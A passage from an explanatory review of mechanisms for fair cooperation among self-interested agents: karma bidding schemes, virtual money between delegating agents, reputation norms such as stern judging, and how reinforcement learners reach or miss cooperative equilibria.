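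The two agents fall short of 7.75 only because one of them sometimes has no points left. If that agent is urgent and the other is not, neither bids, and a coin toss decides. The table shows how the result depends on how many points each agent starts with. The last column gives the discount factor γ above which bidding only when urgent is each agent's best reply.

| Points each | Rounds in which one agent has none | Joint reward per round | Patience needed |
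|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 7.08 | γ above 0.29 |
| 5 | 14% | 7.59 | γ above 0.91 |
| 10 | 7% | 7.67 | γ above 0.97 |

With ten points of karma each, two selfish agents achieve 96% of the possible improvement over alternation. When agents have more karma, they run out less often, but saving takes more patience, because an agent that already has several points may not need the next one for a long time. An impatient agent with plenty of points will spend some of them on slots it hardly needs.

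Elokda, Censi and colleagues describe an alternative to karma by Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in which each agent may report each level of urgency only as often as it is expected to occur. Over enough rounds, agents gain little by lying. But the designer must know how often each agent is urgent and when the game will end. With karma, agents work out for themselves how to spread their spending, and the karma they receive allows the game to continue indefinitely.

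### Equilibrium among strangers

Two cars that meet at a city junction may never meet again, so neither can repay the other directly. Karma still works because the whole population accepts it. To predict how agents will bid, researchers use a dynamic population game, which assumes the population is so large that no single agent affects it.

Two things describe the population: the share of agents at each combination of urgency and karma, called d, and the bidding policy, called π. Together they determine how likely any bid is to win against a random opponent. An agent with urgency u and karma k then chooses the bid b that maximises

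−u × P(lose | b) + γ E[V(u′, k′)].

The first term is the expected loss from having to wait. The second is the discounted value of the agent's next state, where u′ and k′ are its urgency and karma the next time it competes. A higher bid reduces the expected loss but leaves the agent with less karma if it wins.

A stationary Nash equilibrium is a pair (d, π) such that no agent can do better by departing from π when the population is described by d and π, and d stays the same if everyone follows π. Individual balances keep rising and falling, but the share of agents at each balance level does not change, so an agent can use the same policy indefinitely.

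*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) proves that such an equilibrium always exists for this kind of contest if the rules conserve karma on average and an agent's chances change smoothly with the behaviour of the population. The paper leaves open whether there is only one equilibrium and whether agents that learn from experience would reach it. In both this paper and the 2019 one, the researchers computed the equilibrium policies and then simulated agents that followed them.

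### What the simulations found

Censi and colleagues simulated 200 cars over 1,000 periods, and each car met another about once every ten periods. Cars were equally likely to be urgent or not, and a car that had to wait lost 3 if it was urgent and nothing otherwise. Balances ranged from 0 to 12, and winners paid their bids to the losers. The researchers measured inefficiency by the average loss per meeting and unfairness by how much losses differed between cars at the end.

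Tossing a coin was the least efficient and least fair method. A controller that saw every car's urgency and gave priority to the more urgent one was as efficient as possible, but it left some cars much worse off than others. With a discount factor of 0.85, self-interested cars using karma came very close to the controller in both efficiency and fairness. At discount factors above 0.4, karma was also fairer than the controller, because cars that had waited many times had more karma for later bids.

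Cars with a discount factor of 0 bid their entire balance whenever they were urgent, which was bad for the group, though still better than a coin toss. Bidding exactly one point when urgent was less efficient than the equilibrium policies for discount factors of 0.4 and above. When agents can bid any amount, they and the group do better if those with more karma bid more. The results for discount factors of 0.9 and above are less certain, because the calculation may not have settled on an equilibrium.

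Elokda and colleagues compared two payment rules in their 2022 paper. In "pay bid to peer", the winner pays the loser, and in "pay bid to society", all agents share the payment equally. An agent's urgency was usually 1 and occasionally 10, and agents often had some warning before an urgent day. At equilibrium, an agent that expected an urgent day and was low on karma bid nothing until that day.

Sharing payments among all agents did at least as well on efficiency and fairness as direct payment at every discount factor tested, and the difference was largest for impatient agents. When agents cared only about the present and paid each other directly, they bid everything they had. One agent ended up with all the karma, and coin tosses decided contests among the rest. Shared payments give every agent an income, so fewer of them have nothing to bid when they are urgent. Patient agents avoid running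 out by spending carefully, so the choice of rule mattered little for them. Under both rules, they came close to the efficiency of a controller given everyone's urgency, and they shared access far more evenly than it did.

Unlimited patience caused a different problem. Agents that did not discount the future bid one point when urgent and nothing otherwise, however much karma they had. Efficiency remained high, but urgent agents often had no karma while others had large unused balances, so balances no longer evened out access.

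When half the agents had a discount factor of 0.7 and half had 0.99, the more patient agents, those with 0.99, built up more karma and won somewhat more often. Elokda and colleagues removed this advantage by charging a tax of 0.005k² on a balance of k points and sharing the revenue equally among all agents. An agent with 10 points pays half a point, and one with 20 pays two.

### Tests with people

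*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) tested karma on 400 people recruited online. The participants played in groups of 20 for 50 rounds and faced a random, anonymous opponent each round. They started with 9 points, could hold at most 18, and were paid more if their total reward was higher. In half the groups, urgency was 1 or 5 with equal chance. In the others, it was 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise.

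Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than a lottery would on average. The median gain was 5.2% in the groups with frequent, moderate urgency and 9.1% in those with rare, high urgency. Always serving the more urgent person would have produced gains of 33% and 50%, respectively, and the computed equilibrium achieves nearly all of that. People achieved about a sixth of the possible improvement. Their most common mistake was bidding too much when their need was not urgent.

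Elokda and colleagues report that 90% of participants benefited from karma. They ranked the participants by their gains and compared each tenth with the same tenth under a simulated lottery. Karma did better in every tenth except the lowest, which consisted largely of people who had stopped playing. However, the median person in the third-lowest tenth earned 2.2% less than a lottery would have given them on average, so the 90% figure does not mean that 90% of people earned more than they could expect from a lottery.

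Practice or training seems to help. In a smaller test, 28 graduate students from a game theory class had a median gain of 37%, close to the equilibrium level, compared with 13% for online participants under the same rules. People whose bids differed from the equilibrium policy by one point on average did almost as well as the theory predicts, and those off by three points still gained in most versions. Limiting bids to either nothing or half the balance worked about as well as letting people choose their bids freely.

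The researchers also simulated the fixed budgets of Jackson and Sonnenschein with the wrong number of tokens, for example 12 instead of 25. This still achieved about half the possible improvement, more than the online participants did with karma. But the simulated agents reported their urgency as honestly as their tokens allowed, and real people might not.

Food banks in the United States already use a similar scheme, in which they bid for donated food with "shares" and the system redistributes the spent shares at the end of each day. Elokda and colleagues cite Prendergast's 2022 account, which reports more active food banks and a freer flow of donations. The evidence for roads comes from models. *CARMA* (2024) simulates commuters who bid karma for a fast lane, and finds that all of them, whatever their income, do better in the long run than with no scheme.

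### Virtual money between delegating agents

AI agents that hand tasks to each other face a similar problem, because the agent that accepts a task bears the burden while another benefits. In Lu and colleagues' two-step example, agent B remembers directly whether A helped. They also propose virtual money as a shorter record of such help. Each agent's state then includes its balance, and a contract fixes how much it pays the others for each combination of actions. An agent that cannot afford a payment must choose another action. As with karma, the money does not count towards anyone's reward.

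They tested this with two agents that learned separately, each from its own reward. In each 20-step episode, the agents took turns being able to help. Helping reduced the helper's reward by 1 and increased the other agent's by 100. After 5,000 episodes without money, neither agent helped, and both earned 0. With money, each agent started with one unit and could offer it to the other in exchange for help. Both learned to pay every time. Each received help ten times and gave it ten times, for a return of 10 × 100 − 10 × 1 = 990.

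The result shows that simple learning agents can learn that help is worth paying for, but not that they would choose to provide it, because the contract forced an agent to help once the other had paid. In an endless game, an agent with no money would have good reason to help for payment, since giving up a reward of 1 would earn it a unit of money that buys a reward of 100 later. But in a game with 20 steps, the last helper would have no further use for money, so without the binding contract it would refuse, and agents could then refuse at each earlier step too because the money they earned would buy nothing later.

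Lu and colleagues also trained a coordinator to divide school mathematics problems among three language models of different strength. This cost about half as much as always using the strongest model and was slightly more accurate. But the experiment used no virtual money, and a single program made all the decisions, as with the central allocators with memory described earlier. Lu and colleagues leave open how to set the price of each action, which bidding determines in a karma scheme.

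### Balances compared with records of reward

A karma balance tracks favours given and received, so it can quickly diverge from a record of how much each agent has gained. Suppose agent A wins a slot when its urgency is 10, agent B wins one when its urgency is 1, and each pays one point. Their balances are still equal, but A has gained ten times as much. A controller that equalises rewards would favour B until it had gained nine more, whereas karma would give B no priority because the balances are equal.

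With a balance, nobody has to measure rewards or compare them between agents. If winning costs 4 points and an agent receives 2 points per round, it can win in at most half the rounds, and it does best to choose the most urgent ones. Multiplying all its urgencies by ten does not change which rounds those are. An agent therefore gains nothing by exaggerating all its needs by the same factor, whereas a controller that compared reported urgencies would give that agent the resource more often.

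Elokda, Censi and colleagues link this to Nash welfare, which is also unaffected by the units of reward. They show that under certain conditions, the equilibrium of a karma economy maximises long-run Nash welfare, measured by each agent's gain over never getting the resource. In their motorway example, some drivers have an urgency of 2 every day and others an urgency of 9 one day in eight. A controller that maximises the sum of rewards never lets the first group into the fast lane. Maximising Nash welfare gives drivers with rare emergencies more of the most popular times and drivers with steady needs more of the other times.

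Balances also have weaknesses that reward records do not. An agent that runs out of karma just before an emergency cannot show how urgent its need is. Other agents can accumulate karma they never need. For example, if most agents want one resource and a few want only a second, cheaper one, the few may receive more karma than they can spend. Their balances then grow without limit, less karma is left for everyone else, and the equilibrium that maximises Nash welfare does not exist.

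A cap on balances or a tax can prevent this. A tax works much like past-discounting. If every agent pays 10% of its balance each round and the proceeds are shared equally, any lead or shortfall is multiplied by 0.9 each round, so an old favour fades as fast as an old reward does with a past-discount factor of 0.9. The tax discourages hoarding, but it also reduces what an agent can gain by giving way now to save for an emergency far in the future.

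Finally, karma gives no extra help to agents whose needs are always greater. Elokda and colleagues tested this in their 2022 simulations with a population in which most agents were urgent a tenth of the time and a minority were urgent half the time. A controller that knew everyone's urgency gave the minority the resource in 68% of their contests, but with karma they won only 44%. This is a good result if these agents are exaggerating or badly organised, but a poor one if they are ill and need the resource more. A designer can give them a larger share of the redistributed karma, but must then decide whose needs are greater, a comparison that karma otherwise avoids.

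## Records that follow agents from partner to partner

Karma lets strangers repay each other, but many dealings involve no bids or payments. One agent can give up some of its own reward to help another. If the two never meet again, the second agent can't return the favour or punish a refusal. Other agents can do so on its behalf if they know what happened. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity.

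A private record, such as the average reward that a CCC agent keeps, does not help here because it contains nothing about partners the agent has never met. The record has to be public, and there has to be a rule, called a reputation norm, for how each act changes it. Choosing this rule is hard because an agent that refuses to help may be selfish, or it may be punishing a partner that was selfish earlier.

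### Four ways to judge a refusal

The usual model is the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. In the examples here, c is 1 and b is 5. Each agent is publicly either good or bad, and a norm gives the donor a new standing after every decision. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, list four common norms:

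| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The norms agree about how to treat good agents and differ only about bad ones. Image scoring ignores the recipient's standing altogether.

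Suppose agent B refuses to help a good agent and becomes bad. Agent A, which is good, then meets B and refuses to help it. Under image scoring, A becomes bad too. Agent C then refuses to help A and also becomes bad. One selfish refusal has produced three bad agents, although A and C only refused to help bad agents, which someone must do for the scheme to work.

Image scoring gives an agent no incentive to treat good and bad partners differently, because helping either kind preserves its own good standing. Let V be what an agent expects to gain from being good instead of bad. Helping any partner lowers the agent's reward by 1 and earns it V. The agent should therefore help everyone if V is more than 1 and nobody if V is less than 1. It is willing to help good agents and refuse bad ones only when V is exactly 1, and then it is indifferent between helping and refusing. *Simple Records Support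 Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) makes this objection to image scoring in general.

Under simple standing and stern judging, A stays good when it refuses B and also saves 1, so punishing B is now strictly better than helping it. Helping good agents is worthwhile whenever V is more than 1. If agents are equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, and everyone else is good and follows the norm, an agent that refuses a good recipient stays bad until its next turn as donor. With a discount factor γ, it expects to lose 5γ/(2 − γ) before then, which is more than the 1 it saved if γ is above 1/3.

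In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated the evolution of norms by selection and mutation, and a simple and robust norm called stern judging emerged. Under this norm, agents are punished for every unjustified act, but a bad agent regains a good reputation as soon as it acts correctly.

Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 500 simple learning agents with centrally assigned reputations. The agents learned to cooperate under two norms, stern judging and simple standing, but ended up defecting against each other under image scoring and shunning. Under the two norms that produced cooperation, it spread quickly once enough agents treated good and bad partners differently. Fewer such agents were needed under stern judging than under simple standing.

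These norms require more information than image scoring. To judge A's refusal to help B, an observer must know whether B was bad, which depends on whether B's own earlier refusal was justified, which depends on the standing of B's earlier partner, and so on. A central record-keeper that sees every meeting can track standing with one bit per agent, but agents that rely on scattered reports may not be able to.

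### Records of an agent's own acts

Clark and colleagues studied records that depend only on an agent's own actions. In their model, a very large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. An agent's record is the number of times it has defected. New agents start at 0, each agent survives to the next round with probability γ, and a small share ε of cooperative moves is mistakenly recorded as defections.

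Agents follow a tolerant trigger strategy, in which two agents cooperate if both have fewer than K recorded defections and otherwise both defect. An agent that reaches K defections stays in bad standing for the rest of its life.

Whether this works depends on two numbers. Rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Let g be the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator, and l the loss from cooperating with a defector. Clark and colleagues prove that, as lives become long and errors rare, tolerant trigger strategies can sustain cooperation if

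g < l/(1 + l),

and that cooperation under them disappears if g is larger than this.

The limit comes from the problem that agent A faced. The record shows only that an agent defected, so punishing a bad partner adds a mark to the punisher's own record. Suppose an agent one mark away from bad standing meets a bad partner. If it cooperates, it loses l but stays in good standing. If a share μ of the population is in good standing, the agent can then expect μ/(1 − μ) rounds of mutual cooperation, worth 1 each, before it meets another bad partner, ignoring errors and death. It will punish only if l is larger than μ/(1 − μ), which means that μ must be below l/(1 + l).

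There must also be enough good agents to make a clean record valuable. A new agent earns an average of μ per round while it is good. Over its whole life it earns the population average, μ², because two good agents meet in that share of matches. Collecting marks therefore lowers its average by μ(1 − μ). It gets a mark in at least a share 1 − μ of rounds, so its first mark can lower its earnings by no more than about μ. If g is larger than μ, a new agent gains by cheating. The share of good agents must then lie between g and l/(1 + l), and the condition ensures that g is the smaller of the two.

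Simple records work only if the game rewards an agent for matching its partner. An agent must gain much less from defecting when its partner cooperates than when its partner defects. Good agents are then willing to cooperate with each other but not to let bad agents exploit them.

The standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 fail this test because they give g = 1 and l = 1/2, so l/(1 + l) is 1/3. The donation game also fails, because giving lowers an agent's own payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does, so g and l are equal. Clark and colleagues find that in both games, no strategy based on such records can sustain cooperation as a strict equilibrium, one in which every agent would lose by acting differently.

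If the temptation payoff were 4 and the sucker's payoff −2, g would be 0.5 and l would be 1.5. Up to 60% of agents could then be in good standing. At that maximum, two such agents would meet in only 36% of matches, and the average payoff would be about 1.7, closer to the 1 from permanent defection than to the 3 from full cooperation.

The designer also has to choose K carefully. If it is too low, errors soon put nearly everyone in bad standing. If it is too high, agents with clean records can defect many times before it matters. The starting records can matter too. With γ = 0.8, ε = 0.02 and K = 2, a population that starts with clean records settles with 98.6% of agents in good standing, while one that starts with only bad records settles at 64.7%. (All of this assumes that an agent cannot get a clean record by returning under a new name.)

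### Adding the partner's action

Adding the partner's action to an agent's record removes most of these limits. *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, I* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies records that depend on what both agents did in a match, but not on the partner's standing. Such records distinguish defecting against a cooperator from defecting against a defector.

In the prisoner's dilemma, one rule gives an agent a mark when the two actions in its match differ. Two good agents cooperate and get no mark. When a good agent meets a bad one, both defect, and the good agent gets no mark. Punishing a bad agent therefore no longer damages the punisher's record, and nobody has to trace the partner's history. As agents live longer and make fewer errors, the share that cooperate can approach 100%, even with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

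As an odd side effect, the rule also marks an agent that cooperates and gets cheated. In the prisoner's dilemma, a designer could mark only the agent that cheats. The cooperator already gets a lower payoff when its partner defects, so it needs no further penalty.

### Known acceptance thresholds in the ultimatum game

An agent's reputation can also include what treatment it accepts. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder that cares only about this one payoff should accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer offers almost nothing. But *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) reports that when people play, most proposers offer 40 to 50%, and about half of responders reject offers below 30%.

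Their explanation is that a responder known to accept low offers will receive low offers. They first show this in a game with only two possible offers. For example, the offers could be 40% and 10%, with agents taking both roles equally often. Fair agents offer 40% and reject 10%. Stingy agents offer 10% and accept it. Lenient agents offer 40% but would accept 10%.

If proposers know nothing about responders, lenient agents do exactly as well as fair ones while everybody offers 40%, so the number of lenient agents can drift upwards by chance. Stingy agents do better than lenient ones, so once there are enough lenient agents to exploit, the stingy agents take over.

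Now suppose proposers sometimes learn that a responder would accept less, so that those who usually offer 40% offer lenient and stingy responders 35% on average. Fair agents still get 40% from these proposers, so lenient agents can no longer spread among fair ones. A population of fair agents becomes stable, and a population of stingy agents remains so. If only these two kinds are present, fair agents take over once they make up more than 35% of the total. Nowak and colleagues conclude that, with random variation, fairness replaces stinginess in the long run. They find that information about past acceptances also leads to fair offers when agents can choose any offer and any acceptance threshold.

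de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2014), in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, object that any shared agreement gives each side half on average. If everyone offers and accepts 10%, an agent gets 90% as proposer and 10% as responder, which averages 50%. Reputation may help agents settle on an agreement, but they see no direct reason for it to be a generous one.

The objection is right about the averages, but the argument of Nowak and colleagues rests instead on what one agent gains by being known as demanding when others make high offers. The objection matters more for judging whether the outcome is fair. If roles alternate, a convention of offering 10% satisfies any fairness standard based on long-run returns, because all agents earn the same. If some agents always propose and others always respond, the size of the offer determines how much each agent gets.

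de Jong and colleagues also found that adding reputation made no significant difference to their learning agents. But this was not a test of acceptance thresholds. Responders reported the offers they had received, and agents used the reports to choose partners, not to decide what to offer. The reports rarely arrived where they were useful. With 50 agents, only about a quarter of the reports an agent received concerned one of its possible partners.

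### Learning whom to call good

In all these schemes, a designer chooses how an agent's behavior changes its record. Some researchers instead let agents learn the rule themselves, but simple learners often fail to agree on a norm without help.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a social dilemma with its four neighbours. In their method, LR2, every agent learns one policy for playing the game and another for rating its neighbours from 0 to 1. An agent's reputation P is a running average of the ratings it receives. During training, the agent's reward is its game payoff multiplied by

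β + (1 − β)P,

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the payoff counts regardless of reputation.

Suppose mutual cooperation pays 1, defecting against a cooperator pays 1.3, and β is 0.5. A cooperator with a reputation of 0.75 receives a training reward of 0.875 for mutual cooperation, while a defector with a reputation near 0 receives about 0.65 for exploiting a cooperator. Cooperation now earns the higher training reward, although the defector's actual payoff is still higher.

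Ren and colleagues tested how much this contributes by letting agents see reputations without changing their rewards. The table shows the share of cooperative moves after training in two prisoner's dilemmas, where mutual defection gives each agent a reward of 0.

| Method | Temptation 1.1, sucker's payoff −0.1 | Temptation 1.3, sucker's payoff −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reputation visible only | 0.95 | 0.00 |
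| LR2 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The middle row matters most for self-enforcing cooperation. When the temptation was small, agents that learned from their own payoffs cooperated if reputations were visible. When it was larger, they cooperated only if their rewards were changed. A designer who controls training can therefore use LR2 to produce cooperative agents, but LR2 gives little reason to expect cooperation from agents whose owners train them on their real payoffs.

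In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose COOPER, a method that leaves the rewards unchanged. Each agent keeps a private rating of every other agent, from −1 to 1, starting at 0. One part of the agent's network combines its ratings with those its neighbours share. A second part revises its rating of a partner after they play, using their last two encounters. A third chooses actions based on the ratings. All three parts learn from the game's payoffs.

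Most of the experiments used ten agents, paired at random at each step of a 50-step episode. In the donation game, with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3, agents that trained together cooperated 72.6% of the time on a network with a few highly connected agents. Ordinary learning agents ended up defecting. Cooperation never developed without the part that learns from encounters, and it was much lower without shared ratings.

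The result depends on the conditions. Cooperation fell to 38% when all ratings started at 1, and to 47% when agents could lie about their ratings. With the same amount of training, cooperation was 39.8% among 30 agents and 33.6% among 60. The agents also weren't really strangers, since each pair met about five times per episode, often enough for some direct repayment.

Song and colleagues also placed a single COOPER agent among agents that followed fixed rules. In one test, the others defected against any partner with a reputation of 0.5 or less, and each cooperative move raised an agent's reputation by 0.25. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate until the others trusted it. This is good evidence that a learning agent can discover the value of a good record when other agents already reward one.

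### A ledger that leaves out half the favours

Song and colleagues also examined the norm that COOPER agents taught themselves in the donation game when all agents shared ratings with one another. When A gives to B, A lowers its rating of B by about 1, and when A refuses, it raises that rating by about 1. One might instead expect giving to raise the giver's own rating. Agents give to partners rated above −0.3 and refuse those rated below −0.6.

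This resembles a ledger of favours, in which B has used up some credit by receiving help. It also makes agents alternate between giving and refusing. In an example from Song and colleagues, two agents start with ratings of 0 and both give, so each earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and both ratings fall to −1. At the next step both refuse and earn nothing, and the ratings return to 0. Each agent averages 0.1 per step, half of what it would earn if both always gave.

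The paper describes the policy as a Nash equilibrium, arguing that if B refuses at the first step, it earns 0.5 but then loses 0.3 because it has to give while A refuses. B's total for the two steps is 0.2, the same as if it had followed the norm.

But B does not have to give at the second step. A's rating of B depends only on whether A gave to B, so B cannot change it. If B never gives, A still gives at every other step. B then averages 0.25 per step, compared with 0.1 for following the norm, and A averages −0.15. The policy is therefore not an equilibrium under the rule as stated. The trained networks may respond to a persistent defector in ways this simple rule leaves out, but the example does not show that they would.

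A complete ledger would also credit B for giving. Suppose that, as with karma balances, A raises its rating of B by 1 when B gives and lowers it by 1 when A gives. If both give, the ratings stay at 0, so both can keep giving and earn 0.2 at every step. If B never gives, B's rating falls to −1 after A's first gift and stays there, so B gets nothing more.

### Cooperation that leaves a group out

A norm can sustain a high level of cooperation and still treat some agents badly. Smit and Santos studied this in a population split into a 90% majority and a 10% minority. Agents can treat members of their own group differently from outsiders, and a norm can have different rules for judging the two kinds of meeting. Each kind has 16 possible rules, which makes 256 possible norms.

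A minority group can lose out when stern judging applies within each group but refusing an outsider always counts as good. Majority agents can then help each other and refuse the minority without harming their own standing. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, a majority agent that refuses a good member of its own group can expect to lose up to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 before its next turn as donor, so it does better to help. For a minority agent, only one donor in ten takes its standing into account. It risks at most 0.5 by refusing, which is less than the cost of helping, so the minority stops cooperating even within its own group.

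About 81% of meetings would then be between two majority agents, so cooperation would look high overall. Smit and Santos therefore also measure fairness by dividing the worse-off group's average payoff by the better-off group's, which gives zero in this example.

They checked every combination of a norm and one strategy for each group, 65,536 in total, to see which were evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few agents with a different strategy would earn less and die out. Universal defection was stable under all 256 norms. Another 96 combinations were also stable:

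- In 68, the minority always defected and the majority's treatment of a partner depended on its group.
- In 18, both groups ignored group membership.
- In 10, both groups took group membership into account.

No combination was stable if the majority always defected and the minority cooperated. Combinations in which one group ignored membership while the other discriminated were also unstable, because a group no longer benefits from discriminating when everyone in the other group treats all agents alike.

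A biased norm does not always lead to biased treatment. Some norms that judged meetings within groups differently from meetings between groups still supported high cooperation and nearly equal payoffs. The best results came from using stern judging or simple standing for each kind of meeting, whether or not both used the same one. Cooperation also stayed high when image scoring applied between groups, as long as one of those two norms applied within them. This could be useful when little is known about outsiders, because image scoring requires knowing only the donor's action.

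Smit and Santos then trained 45 majority and 5 minority agents by reinforcement learning, with the benefit of receiving help set at ten times the cost of giving it. Several norms that should in theory have supported fair cooperation led to less cooperation, less fairness, or both. Cooperation and fairness fell very little under stern judging and its close variants. When the benefit was smaller relative to the cost, even stern judging often failed unless some agents started out helping only good partners, regardless of group.

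## Training agents to find the fair outcome

Learning agents may never reach a fair equilibrium even when one exists, as Smit and Santos's trained agents illustrate. Agents start out acting at random, and nearly every game with a record also has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the record and defects.

### Why learners often end up defecting

Suppose two agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with discount factor γ = 0.9, and each either plays grim trigger or always defects. The table gives the row agent's total discounted reward.

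| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so the game has a good equilibrium and a bad one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together. Grim trigger is the better choice if the partner uses it with probability at least (1 − γ)/(3γ − 1). This threshold is about 6% at γ = 0.9 but 50% at γ = 0.6, so patient agents need much less confidence that their partner will use grim trigger too.

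Learning agents don't choose between two finished strategies, however. In Q-learning, a common method, an agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each for the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in state s′, it updates the estimate by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explores by acting at random. This works reliably for a lone agent in an environment that stays the same. With several learners, each agent's environment includes the others, and they keep changing.

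At first the partner acts at random, so an agent's conduct has no effect on how the partner treats it. Defecting then earns 3 per round on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so both agents learn to defect before either starts to reciprocate. After that, an agent that cooperates while its partner defects gets 0 instead of 1. If each agent acts at random in 10% of rounds, both cooperate in only one round in 400, which is too rare for them to learn how much lasting cooperation would earn.

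### Ten learners with a reputation system

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) tested whether a good reputation norm solves this problem. Ten Q-learners met in random pairs, and each could give up 1 unit of reward to give the other a larger benefit. A central observer labelled every agent 1 or 0 under the stern judging norm. The labels had no built-in meaning, so the agents had to learn how to respond to them. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters, with η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

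With a benefit of 5, evolutionary models in which agents copy their more successful peers predict 70 to 75% cooperation. At that benefit, the Q-learners cooperated hardly more than they did under a useless norm that labelled everyone 0. Even with a benefit of 10, they reached only about 40% cooperation. In most runs, the agents ended up defecting regardless of their partner's label.

The choice of state may have contributed. Q-learning credits an action for its later effects only through the next state, so an agent's own reputation has to be part of its state. If the state contains only the partner's reputation, and the next partner is chosen at random, the next state doesn't depend on whether the agent cooperated, so cooperation looks worse by exactly the reward the agent gives up to cooperate. The paper describes the agents' rules as depending on both reputations, but it describes the training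 states as the partners' reputations.

Adding a few "steering" agents, which never learned and cooperated only with partners labelled 1, greatly increased cooperation. With a benefit of 5, cooperation rose abruptly once two of the ten agents were steering agents, and the other eight learned the same rule. A 20% share was also enough in populations of other sizes. The steering agents made defection less profitable and settled which label meant "good". They did not change how anyone was rewarded, so the learners were still pursuing their own payoffs.

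Anastassacos and colleagues also tried what they call introspection. An agent's training reward becomes

(1 − w)U + wS,

where U is its actual payoff, S is what its policy would earn against a copy of itself, and w is the weight on the imagined encounter. With a benefit of 5, an agent that always cooperates gets 4 against its copy, and one that always defects gets 0. Switching to cooperation therefore lowers U by 1 and raises S by 4, so it pays even in a single encounter if w is above 1/5.

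Introspection alone produced at most 75% cooperation. Nearly all the agents learned to treat the two labels differently, but some cooperated with partners labelled 1 and others with partners labelled 0. Making steering agents 5% of the population resolved this disagreement and raised cooperation to at least 90%.

The task became much harder when the agents also had to assign the labels. A randomly chosen agent judged each encounter and received no reward for judging well. Without help, the learners all defected. When half the population consisted of steering agents, the learners cooperated 30% of the time, and adding introspection raised this to 80%. They mostly settled on image scoring. Clark and colleagues' objection to that norm still stands, because it concerns agents that, unlike introspective agents, care only about their own payoffs.

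### What learners with short recall can reach

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that independent learners can at least stay at a cooperative equilibrium. The agents learn separately, and each remembers a fixed number of recent rounds. For any average payoffs that the folk theorem allows, if the agents are patient enough, some finite recall length allows an equilibrium close to those payoffs in which every deviation brings a definite loss. If the agents' Q-tables start close enough to that equilibrium and they learn in small, shrinking steps, they keep choosing its actions forever with probability as close to 1 as desired.

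Deviating must lead to a definite loss, so that small errors in an agent's value estimates don't change its choice. Under grim trigger with γ = 0.9, an agent with no defections on record values cooperating at 30 and defecting at 14. After a defection, it values defecting at 10 and cooperating at 9. Estimates that are off by less than half a point still lead to the right action in both states. At γ = 1/2, cooperating and defecting are both worth 6 when there are no defections on record, so the slightest error can end cooperation.

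Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove a similar result for gradient learning, in which an agent gradually shifts its probabilities towards strategies with higher returns. Gradient learners converge to the equilibrium's behaviour in situations that arise, but may respond differently to histories that never occur. Both results extend from agents that remember recent rounds to agents with any finite set of memory states, which would include a record with a limited number of values.

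These results do not favour fair outcomes over unfair ones. Every deviation from permanent defection also lowers the deviator's payoff, by 1 point in the example, so learners that start near permanent defection stay there too. Learners could equally settle near the lopsided payoffs of 4.3 and 1.01. Where they end up depends on how wide a range of starting points leads to each equilibrium, which Askenazi-Golan and colleagues do not establish.

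### A learning rule that favours the worst-off agent

In October 2026, Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, showed that one kind of learner does select among equilibria in a predictable way. Their agents repeat the following steps:

1. Each agent holds a belief about how the others act in every state. It plays an approximate best reply to that belief for a long stretch.
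2. From time to time, it tests the belief against what it has observed. If the belief fails, the agent draws a new one at random.
3. If the belief passes, the agent still replaces it with probability ξ^f(V). Here ξ is a small number, V is the discounted return the agent expects, and f is an increasing function.

An agent that is doing well therefore rarely explores. Suppose ξ is 0.1 and f converts V to an average payoff per round. An agent then abandons a correct belief with probability 0.1 under mutual defection, but only 0.001 (0.1³) under mutual cooperation. If one agent gets 4.3 and the other 1.01, the exploited agent explores with probability 0.098, so this outcome is about as fragile as mutual defection.

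Wang and Wu prove that as ξ approaches zero, the agents spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest f(V). If all agents use the same f, these equilibria meet the worst-off standard of fairness, although no agent's reward includes concern for the others.

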